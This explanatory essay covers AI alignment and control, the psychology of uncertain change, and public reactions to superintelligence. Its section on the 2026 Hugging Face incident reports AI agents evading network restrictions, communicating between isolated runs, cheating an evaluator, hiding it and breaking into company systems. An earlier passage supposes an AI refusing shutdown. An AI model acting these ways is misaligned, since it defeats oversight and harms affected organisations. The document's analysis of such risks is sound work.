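Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If researchers solved it, nobody would have to fear an AI filling the universe with unwanted park benches. But an AI that did exactly what its owner wished could still leave everyone in a world they didn't understand. Vinge may have felt this too, since he added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of the gods.

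He didn't expect anyone to build such a servant. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than a machine without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous version. This is an argument about control, and it would apply just as well if people could foresee everything the machines would do.

Alignment might also relieve the fear of the unknown. People wouldn't need to foresee the future if they could trust an aligned AI to steer away from worlds they would hate. This argument works well where people already know what they want, such as an end to disease and hunger. It works less well for changes that alter people's preferences, like becoming a vampire in Paul's example, because an AI instructed to give people what they want has no clear target if it can also change what they want.

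MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people should prepare for much more than misaligned AI. They reject the "all or nothing" view that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and AI solves all the other problems. Those problems include a small group using superintelligence to seize power, new weapons such as drone swarms, and disputes over the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Some could arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to help. Others require agreements that people can make only beforehand. A deal to share power is one example, presumably because whoever already has a superintelligence has little reason to agree to it.

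Most of these problems are easy enough to foresee, apart from technologies that nobody has thought of yet, so they give only limited support to the fear of an unknowable future. Many of them are dangers from other people, and better control of AI can make those worse, since a machine that obeys its owner perfectly would be very useful to a would-be dictator. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expressed a related worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it.

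People could also lose control of an aligned AI. An AI that cared about people might refuse to let them switch it off because it could see they were making a mistake. This would be a loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' definition, even if everyone was better off for it.

### Control without understanding

People control many things they don't understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still don't fully know how these drugs make people unconscious. But an anaesthetist can choose the dose, watch the patient's breathing and stop the drug. The patient understands even less but knows that success means waking up afterwards having felt nothing. Similarly, someone who copies a chess engine's moves may find them baffling, but the rules determine who has won, and the player can stop taking the engine's advice at any time.

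Delegation works in these cases because people know what result they want and can recognise it. They can also draw on a long record of earlier cases, and they have a way to stop.

Suppose a superintelligence proposes 40,000 linked changes to a country's laws, currency and schools, and forecasts that people will be much better off in 30 years. The minister who has to approve the plan can't follow the reasoning. No country has tried anything like it, and it would be hard to undo once people had built their lives around it. If the plan also changes what people value, the minister may not be able to tell even afterwards whether it worked. The minister has a real choice about whether to trust the machine, but no other say in the plan.

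A veto doesn't help much either. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful and an overseer can't tell which. Blocking 100 at random would stop about 5 harmful proposals and 95 others. About 5% of the remaining 900 would still be harmful, so the overseer would have reduced the amount of change without making it any better. Blocking every proposal would prevent all the harm but also the benefits.

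The three abilities in the UN panel's definition therefore require different amounts of understanding. People can stop something they hardly understand. Officials closed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge shortly before it collapsed in 1940, although engineers didn't yet know why a moderate wind was making it twist. Constraining a system takes more knowledge, because people have to know which limits matter. To direct it, they have to understand the options well enough to prefer one. So people with formal control over an incomprehensible world could halt it, but they couldn't really choose where it went.

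Even stopping a system requires people to notice that something is wrong. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with AI's capabilities, and that people can't control what they can't see. But people can act on a warning without a full explanation of how a model thinks, which interpretability researchers have struggled to provide.

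Vinge's servant grants every "safe wish", to which he added "whatever that means". If the owner can't follow the effects of a wish, the servant has to decide whether it is safe, so it makes the most important judgements even though it never disobeys. The servant's spare time is also a problem. If a thousand times the ability means a thousand times the output, a servant that spends 0.1% of its time on wishes does about as much for its owner as the owner could do alone. It spends the rest of its time doing 999 times as much of something else, which the owner hasn't asked for and may not understand.

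### Losing control without a takeover

An off switch is of little use if pressing it would do too much harm. If AI systems ran a country's hospitals, power stations and food supply, and few people still knew how to do that work, switching them off could kill a great many people. Regaining control would be possible but "extremely costly", which meets the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues call this kind of case *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. Their discussion is mainly about *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight.

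Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a passive loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to keep them going. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can prosper without people and have less reason to look after them. People might still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have less influence. Companies that no longer depended on human workers or customers could press governments for favourable laws, and governments funded by taxes on those companies could worry less about voters. Countries with large oil revenues are a partial precedent, since a government that doesn't need to tax its people often listens to them less.

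All of this could happen without any AI system rebelling. Each system could do what its user asked, and each company or government could have good reasons to hand a little more work to AI. Nobody would control the overall result, even though somebody controlled each system. This scenario is also hard to place in the table. People might not notice what was happening, or they might understand it perfectly and be unable to stop it, because anyone who held back alone would lose to competitors.

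Critics reply that this is unlikely if AI systems really are aligned with the people who use them. An aligned adviser would warn its owner about a policy that would leave them powerless and suggest ways to avoid it. Because the owners of AI companies would also be human, these critics think it is more realistic to fear that a few people will gain power over everyone else than that humanity as a whole will lose it.

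The criticism is fair, but a warning doesn't solve the problem of competition. Two countries in an arms race may both have excellent advisers who tell them they would be better off if neither armed, and each may still be afraid to stop first. AI could help by finding agreements that both sides would accept and checking that they kept to them. Whether that would be enough probably depends on when people start, because workers and voters have far more to bargain with while institutions still need them.

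### The Hugging Face incident

The fear of losing control became much less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July. They communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

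The incident is similar to the park bench example, because investigators could work out afterwards what the agents had done and roughly why. The agents' aim, to find out how a test was marked, is easy for people to understand. People stopped the incident, so it wasn't a loss of control in the strictest sense, but it supports the fear of losing control much more than the fear of an unknowable world.

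Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat uncertainty about that risk as evidence that AI would stay controllable. That seems right, since uncertainty isn't evidence for either outcome.

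Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which has a long record in other industries. The panel had said that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, so the two sides disagree more about what deserves attention than about what went wrong. They could both be right, since a company can be at fault for failing to contain an AI system and it still matters how dangerous that system is.

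### Two fears in one sentence

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He worried that within a year, or even six months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Two months later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a similar warning that AI might soon improve itself in ways that people "can't fully understand or guarantee we could control" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

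Both men join the two fears with an "and" or "or", but they are talking about understanding AI systems, whereas Vinge meant understanding the world those systems would create. Understanding a system is mostly a way to control it. An engineer who knows why a model cheats has a better chance of preventing the cheating, but may still have no idea what life will be like after an intelligence explosion.

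Their proposals reflect this. Burnham wants countries to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Amodei's first essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among democratic countries, and then worldwide coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, testing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

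| Remedy | Fear of losing control | Fear of an unforeseeable world |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and evaluators inside companies | Yes: outsiders may catch dangerous behaviour that a company misses or hides | Very little: they examine the system, not the society it will change |
| Fast reporting of incidents | Yes: other developers can fix the same weakness | No: it covers only what has already happened |
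| Legal liability for companies | Yes: it makes carelessness expensive | No: courts usually need a harm that somebody can identify |
| Limits on how fast AI improves AI | Yes: they leave time to test each model | Partly: people can see some effects before the next change arrives |
| Time for public deliberation | Indirectly: voters may demand stronger safeguards | Yes, if people can learn something useful about the choices |

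Burnham's first guardrail is harder to meet than it looks. People can easily tell that an AI is going wrong when it breaks into another company's computers, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a plan to reorganise the economy was going wrong. Control is uncertain even when failures are easy to recognise. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

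Slowing down does the most to address both fears, but each calls for a different length of delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, because researchers can now learn a lot from existing models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the weaker models of that time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He suggests that new legislation include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That may be long enough to run tests. But if a century of progress were happening in a decade, 90 days would bring as much change as two and a half years at the normal pace, and that is too little time for a society to decide what kind of future it wants.

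Amodei also wants the extra time to allow public deliberation, but he mostly assumes that carefully built AI will lead to a good future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. The complaint is reasonable, because a company could carry out every safety measure on Amodei's list and still build something that changed the world in ways most people would have refused.

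Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks instead who should decide how fast AI development goes. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Burnham argues that elected governments should shape AI's future. Britain can't do this alone because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so he plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement.

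## What experiments show about how people judge uncertain and unfamiliar change

Extra time for public deliberation about AI is more useful if people are good at judging unfamiliar changes. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this ability using coloured chips, electric shocks and questionnaires about the next ten years, none of which closely resembles an intelligence explosion. Some results suggest that people would dread a future they can't foresee, while others suggest that they would hardly think about it.

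### Known and unknown odds

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to imagine two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, and the other holds them in unknown proportions. Anyone who draws a ball of the colour they bet on wins $100. Most people preferred the urn with known odds whether they bet on red or black.

No probabilities can explain both choices. If people avoid the unknown urn when betting on red because they think it has fewer than 50 red balls, they should think it has more than 50 black ones and prefer it when betting on black. Ellsberg put such choices to economists and statisticians at seminars. One of them, Leonard Savage, had written the leading theory of rational choice, and his preferences violated its rules.

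This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg explained it by supposing that people give some weight to their best estimate and the rest to the worst case that fits what they know. For the unknown urn, the best estimate is a 50% chance of winning and the worst case is 0%. Someone who weights them equally treats the bet as a 25% chance, whichever colour they choose, so they prefer the known urn both times. The same rule predicts that people who give much weight to the worst case will dread an intelligence explosion even if their best estimate is hopeful, because nobody can yet rule out that it would kill everyone.

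Later experiments found that people don't always avoid unknown odds. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, had 501 people choose, for real money, between a bag of coloured chips in known proportions and a bag in unknown proportions. Participants picked their own winning or losing colour before they learned anything about the bets, so they had no reason to suspect the experimenters had rigged the unknown bag. Each person faced one of seven bets.

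| Bet, with the odds in the known bag | Share who chose the unknown bag |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% |
| 50% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 34.2% |
| 90% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 58.0% |
| 10% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 67.1% |

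Only about 70 people faced each bet, so the figures near 50% could easily be due to chance. Most people's preferences were also weak. Kocher and colleagues varied the odds in the known bag to measure how much people would give up to avoid the unknown one, and between 63% and 82% of participants, depending on the bet, chose as someone with no preference would. The published version's milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), is easier to defend, since clear majorities avoided the unknown bag in two of the seven bets.

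If these results carry over to AI, people's reactions should depend on how they see the present. Someone who thinks superintelligence is about as likely to be wonderful as terrible faces something like the even bet on €10, where two-thirds of people preferred known odds. Someone who thinks humanity is probably doomed without it, as Brin did in 1998, faces something more like the last bet in the table, where two-thirds preferred unknown odds.

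But participants could always choose a bag with known odds. The public has no such option, because the future without superintelligence is uncertain too. Ambiguity aversion would count against superintelligence only if people thought its odds were harder to know than those of a future without it.

### Waiting for a shock

Uncertainty can also be unpleasant when people have no choice to make. de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, had 45 people play a computer game in which they guessed whether a snake was hiding under a rock. Whenever there was a snake, they got a painful electric shock on the hand, even if they had guessed correctly. Over 320 turns, the chance of a snake under each of two rocks changed every 26 to 38 turns, so players had to keep relearning it.

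The researchers used each player's guesses to estimate how likely that player thought a shock was. They measured uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is that probability, which gives 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. Players reported more stress when uncertainty was higher, after allowing for how many shocks they had just received. Their pupils also widened and their skin conducted electricity better, both signs of stress. A shock with a 50% chance of coming was therefore more stressful than one that was nearly certain.

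This finding concerns a different kind of uncertainty from Ellsberg's, though the two results look similar. De Berker and colleagues distinguished the randomness of the outcome from uncertainty about the odds and about whether the odds were changing, and found that randomness best predicted reported stress. Ellsberg's two urns are equally random on the best estimate and differ only in how uncertain the odds are. The shock experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that unknown odds are especially stressful.

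Taken literally, the result also implies, implausibly, that someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe from AI is 90% will be calmer than someone who thinks it is 50%. People can brace themselves for a brief shock they know is coming, but being sure that a disaster will kill their children is unlikely to calm them.

Players whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely were better at guessing where the snakes were. Stress may help people learn the odds, or people who learn the odds well may have stress that follows the uncertainty more closely. The players found out within seconds whether they were right, but people who worry about superintelligence may wait years for an answer, and their stress does little to help them learn in the meantime.

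### Is every fear a fear of the unknown?

In 2016 the psychologist Nicholas Carleton proposed that fear of the unknown may be the most basic human fear. According to *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect*, he argues that it is inborn, that evolution would have favoured it, and that it can't be broken down into simpler fears. He also thinks people can trace other fears back to it by asking what frightens them, then asking what is frightening about each answer. Someone afraid of flying might say that the plane could crash, then that they could die, and finally that they don't know what happens after death.

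This method makes the theory too easy to confirm, because anyone who asks enough questions will find something unknown in every fear about the future. Some fears don't seem to depend on the unknown. A patient who has had a painful procedure five times may know exactly what the sixth will be like and still fear the pain.

People differ in their intolerance of uncertainty, a lasting tendency to find it hard to bear the feeling that important information is missing. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires. A common version has 12 statements, such as "Unforeseen events upset me greatly", which people rate from 1 to 5. *Transdiagnostic factors in symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress* describes the trait as having two parts, a desire for the future to be predictable and a tendency to freeze when it isn't. People with high scores tend to have more symptoms of anxiety, depression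 and eating disorders.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, whole societies faced something new. *On the Nature of Fear and Anxiety Triggered by COVID-19* describes a study in which people who were less able to tolerate uncertainty were more afraid of the virus, apparently because they kept going over the same worries. This is only a correlation, and generally anxious people may score high on both intolerance of uncertainty and fear of the virus.

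If the same pattern holds for AI, two people who give the same forecast the same probability could differ greatly in how afraid they are. The strength of someone's fear would then be poor evidence about the danger, and the most frightened people might also be the least able to act. *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* defines fear of the unknown in terms of the *perceived* absence of information. If that perception is what frightens people, a confident story about the future should calm them whether or not it is true.

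### The pull of the present

Status quo bias predicts that people will oppose a radical change even if they don't fear it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave people a series of imaginary decisions, including how to invest an inheritance. Some had inherited cash, while others had inherited money already in one of the investments. People were more likely to choose an investment if the money was already there, although moving it would have cost almost nothing. The bias also appeared when university staff chose their own health and retirement plans.

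These results have held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* (2021) repeated four of the original decisions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans. The bias appeared clearly in three of the four decisions, those about investments, choosing a job, and dividing a budget.

*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* suggests that status quo bias may be stronger when the options are very different. If so, we should expect people to strongly resist a world transformed by superintelligence, since few options could differ more from the present one.

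But the status quo is ambiguous in the case of AI. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe it as doing nothing or keeping to an earlier decision. In their experiments, doing nothing left people's circumstances as they were, but with AI it means letting companies go on building more capable systems, which may end the present way of life. Governments would have to do something new and difficult to keep life as it is. So status quo bias could make people hostile to a superintelligent future and also reluctant to support the laws that would prevent it. This fits Ji's idea that people can drift into a new life without choosing it.

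### Expecting to stay the same

People may also misjudge the future because they underestimate how much they themselves will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality test. Some then filled it in as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the past one. For example, 18-year-olds predicted less change than 28-year-olds remembered. The results were similar for values and for preferences such as favourite food.

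To check whether the older people had exaggerated how much they had changed, Quoidbach and colleagues used a survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 other Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change and lower scores mean more change, these people scored 0.52. In the new study, remembered change came to 0.51 and predicted change to 0.65. This suggests that the memories were about right and that people predicted too little change, although the two groups took different tests.

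One of the studies is much less convincing. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band play in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play next week. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay because they expect their tastes to last. The Psychologist, a British magazine, objected that people know how their old favourite turned out. The band may have made bad albums since, or they may have already seen it several times.

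The main method can also miss change that people expect. Suppose a woman rates her sociability at 5 out of 7 and thinks it is equally likely to rise or fall by one point. Her best prediction is 5, which the study would record as expecting no change, even though she is sure that she will change. Quoidbach and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". Again, those asked about the future expected less change than those asked about the past remembered. But this version still relies on memories, and has no measure of actual change to compare them with.

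A better test follows the same people over time. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, people changed more than they had predicted, mainly because they hadn't expected to get worse. This table shows the first group's results on one personality test, which scored traits such as conscientiousness from 0 to 100.

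| Students | Average change they predicted | Average change that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 77 whose scores rose | +7.7 | +13.1 |
| 78 whose scores fell | +3.6 | −12.3 |
| All 155 | +5.7 | +0.3 |

Some of this measured change is noise, since people give slightly different answers whenever they repeat a test. Noise makes actual change look larger and so exaggerates the illusion. Noise is less likely to explain why the students as a group expected to improve by 5.7 points but hardly improved.

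The end of history illusion is weaker for life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 American adults over about 18 years. Only 36% expected too little change over the next decade, while 38% were about right and 26% expected too much. Younger people tended to expect too much improvement and older people too much decline.

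Quoidbach and colleagues replied in 2020 that people had still expected too little change on average. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, agreed with the calculation. On a scale from 0 to 10, people had predicted an average change of 0.82 points, up or down, and experienced one of 0.97. But these averages don't distinguish improvement from decline, and most individuals hadn't underestimated the change. The illusion may also depend on culture, since *The Psychologist* reports that Haas and Omura found differences between Japanese and American adults.

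The illusion might make people indifferent to a radical future, because someone who expects little to change has little reason to prepare. But these studies asked people about themselves, not about the world, so a person could expect AI to transform society and still expect to keep the same tastes and values. That person might feel dread, because they would be imagining themselves, much as they are now, stuck in a world that suits other people.

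### How long feelings last

Gilbert and Wilson, two of the psychologists behind the end of history studies, also researched affective forecasting, which is how people predict their own feelings. They found that people often overestimate how strongly an event will affect them and for how long. In a 1998 study, junior academics expected to be much less happy for years if their university refused them a permanent post. Academics who had been refused one in the past five years were not much less happy than those who had got one.

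Gilbert and Wilson give two main reasons for this. People focus on the event and forget that the rest of their lives will go on. They also underestimate how good they are at making the best of a bad outcome, for example by deciding that they never liked the university anyway.

Other psychologists think the method exaggerates the error. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that people who are asked how they will feel if they lose an election take the question to be about the election, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. When the two questions matched, people's forecasts were much more accurate. Gilbert and Wilson disputed this. People also don't adapt to everything. Long-term surveys have found that severe disability and unemployment can lower people's satisfaction with life for many years.

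These findings suggest that people would overestimate both how miserable and how delighted a transformed world would make them. Karnofsky's respondents may have made this mistake when they disliked his descriptions of utopia. But a rejected academic still has the same friends, home and hobbies. If an intelligence explosion changed all of these at once, much less of ordinary life would be left to help people adjust. It might also keep changing things faster than people could get used to them. Even people who adapted happily could have lost something that mattered, as Job's second family suggests.

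### Near and far

Construal level theory suggests another reason why people might be indifferent. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, involve unfamiliar people, or are unlikely to happen. For example, someone might think of love and celebration when a wedding is a year away, but of shoes and train times the day before. If the theory is right, people would think of a far-off superintelligence as "progress" or "the end of humanity" and feel little about it until it seemed close.

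The theory has done badly in large replications. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between a concrete and a more abstract description of everyday actions. For locking a door, the choices were putting a key in the lock or securing the house. People who imagined doing the actions next year chose the abstract description for 9.41 of 19 actions on average, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.92 in the original 1998 study.

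Distance in space and low probability made no clear difference to how abstractly people thought. Social distance at first seemed to make people think more concretely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But the abstract descriptions were more flattering, and people preferred flattering descriptions of those close to them. The effect disappeared once Calderon and colleagues accounted for this preference.

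Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They blamed inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and reported that a reanalysis and a new experiment both showed an effect of distance in time. Some of these complaints don't explain much. When Calderon and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a comprehension check, the effect of time stayed at 0.08, and they found no sign that results depended on country or language.

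Other evidence also counts against construal level theory. Researchers at SIPS (2025), a psychology conference, reported repeating 20 randomly selected studies of the theory with larger samples, 6,513 people in all, and 19 failed to replicate. The Replication Index blog post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had already found no credible evidence for the theory in the published studies after correcting for bias. It predicted that the replication might still find a statistically significant effect because its sample was so large.

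Distance in time may slightly affect how abstractly people think, but a difference of 0.3 answers out of 19 is too small to explain why a society ignores a threat. People may ignore distant changes for simpler reasons, such as having more urgent problems or not believing the forecasts.

### Dread and indifference

The experiments on uncertainty seem to predict dread, while the end of history illusion and construal level theory seem to predict indifference. Both can be true of the same person, partly because the situations differ. Someone waiting for a shock can't easily think about anything else, and someone choosing between two bags has to consider the odds, but in ordinary life people can go for weeks without thinking about superintelligence. A woman might be horrified by a survey question about human extinction and then spend the evening planning her pension. If this explanation is right,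 the experiments on uncertainty probably exaggerate the dread people feel on a normal day, but they may be a good guide to how people would react if events forced them to pay attention.

These experiments are harder to apply to a change whose possible outcomes people don't know. In Ellsberg's experiment, people know that the urn contains only red and black balls. In the snake game, every player knew what a shock felt like after a few turns. People thinking about life after an intelligence explosion may be unable to list the possible outcomes, let alone imagine them all.

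An experiment about AI could test some of these predictions. Researchers could tell one group that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and another that experts' estimates range from 1% to 19%, with an average of 10%. If people dislike unknown odds, the second group should be more opposed to building superintelligence. Half of each group could read that development will continue unless governments stop it, and the other half that a ban is in force unless governments lift it. If status quo bias matters more than fear of the unknown, people should tend to support whichever policy is already in place, even when it allows development to continue.

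## How people have responded to the prospect of superintelligence

People have been reacting to the prospect of superintelligence for decades, but seldom to the same version of it. In the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay, however, thirteen people replied to the same text. They had much the same evidence, and very little of it, because no machine then had anything like general intelligence. Their replies still ranged from devotion to indifference.

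### Thirteen replies to one essay

Many of Vinge's admirers refused to speculate about life after the Singularity. Sandberg likened this to appealing to God's will, and Hanson blamed it on the word "unknowable". Sandberg separated three ideas that people conflated: a leap into something more than human, a point where progress is fastest and starts to slow, and a time after which events are too strange to predict. He thought the leap was the most dangerous of the three because it is so overwhelming that people who see it as destiny feel helpless and stop asking what they could do.

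Refusing to speculate can be a modest response, but people rarely stick to it. Yudkowsky's answer to what life would be like after the Singularity was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet in the same essay he declared that human society would evaporate and that the Singularity was a good thing. He couldn't be that sure it would be good if he had no idea what was coming.

Brin placed the Singularity in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence. For most of history, people expected to reach a higher state through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. In the 20th century, some began to expect it from knowledge and skill. Marxists and Freudians thought their theories, rationally applied, would make people happier. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human species, and later enthusiasts promised nuclear power too cheap to meter and colonies in space. Brin noticed that people with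 such hopes often have contempt for their own society.

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people who had heard of the Singularity third-hand were dismissing it as "geek religion" without hearing any of the arguments. Brin's history is a decent reason to distrust anyone who promises salvation soon, but it is evidence about believers and can't settle what machines will do. In the same way, people had to study reactors to learn that nuclear power works and isn't free. Brin himself thought a Singularity was likely.

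Others expected ordinary life to continue. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought most of humanity wouldn't take part in the transformation and would barely notice it. He expected those who did leap ahead to still suffer power failures and glitches, and to need protection from other people's envy. Max More wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

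A few contributors wanted to plan. The writer Damien Broderick called for "not reverence but hard thinking and public dialogue", arguing that people who put off the analysis as too frightening or too silly would lose their chance to influence the outcome. Mitchell Porter proposed listing the assumptions on which scenarios differ and making each one an axis of a grid, so that the empty cells would show which futures nobody had thought through.

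Hardly anyone in the exchange expressed dread of the Singularity. Chislenko found it threatening, but he proposed a cure. Brin was more afraid of a world without a Singularity. Dread was probably rare because the participants came from an email list for enthusiasts of radical technology.

The contributors also tended to use the methods of their own fields. Nielsen, a physicist, looked for physical limits, and Bostrom, a philosopher, analyzed the concept. More remarked that the idea of an overnight transformation "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist". His remark fits Vinge, who taught computer science, and Hanson, Vinge's most persistent critic, who became an economist.

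### Yudkowsky's change of allegiance

In his 1998 reply, Yudkowsky warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He didn't know whether the Singularity would improve people or take them apart for their atoms, and he said he would side against humanity if he had to choose. He trusted smarter minds to find out what is good and do it. For the same reason, he thought it a hideously bad idea for programmers to give an AI goals of their own choosing. He wanted the AI to work out its goals by logic, and expected it to become inert if its reasoning went wrong.

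In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to build such a machine. Within a few years he had changed his mind. In essays from 2008 about his youth, he described giving up the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the right thing to do and therefore do it. He had come to see intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, whatever the goal is. On this view, a machine that took people apart for their atoms might be making no mistake by its own standards. He spent much of the next two decades working on how to give an AI goals that people would want it to have, a problem he had once told programmers to leave alone. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

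His view of how powerful AI would become hardly changed over this period. He went from welcoming it to dreading it because he dropped one premise, that intelligence brings goodness, which he had admitted even in 1998 might be false. He changed his mind because of an argument, not an experiment, and he couldn't have learned much about the question from the AI systems of the early 2000s. He deserves credit for following the argument, but he has been very confident in two opposite directions, so readers should check the argument rather than rely on his confidence.

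### Two messages to the public

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is the best-known recent argument that ordinary life will continue. He wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". In the singularity, he wrote, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". For example, people are amazed when an AI writes a beautiful paragraph, and soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, though he also thought the decade would be wildly different in other important ways.

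Altman is right that people get used to AI quickly. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center study by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. But people also get used to danger, as those who live on the slopes of volcanoes do. Treating wonders as routine is a feature of human attention, and we can infer little from it about where the technology is going or whether people will have time to adjust.

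Americans have become more familiar with AI but not more comfortable with it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years. The share who say it does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the last year.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. Altman and the signatories agree on much, including that very powerful AI may be close. But the employees wanted someone to be able to control the pace of change, whereas Altman's essay is mostly about how people will adapt to it.

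Both messages came from people whose income depends on AI, so that alone can't explain why they differ. A chief executive has an interest in keeping the public calm. The employees had less to gain from asking for a slowdown, which makes their warning harder to dismiss as salesmanship, although a slowdown can benefit companies that are already ahead. In September 2026, Altman himself backed Amodei's call to slow down.

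### Too fast, in poll after poll

Americans have given steady answers about the pace of AI. Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in a poll that ended on 1 June. Its sample was 1,604, according to Weimer (2026) in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*. The AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults in late September, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

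| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The Hugging Face incident and the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations both became public between the second poll and the third. Neither seems to have changed the total, though the pollsters used different methods, which could hide a small change.

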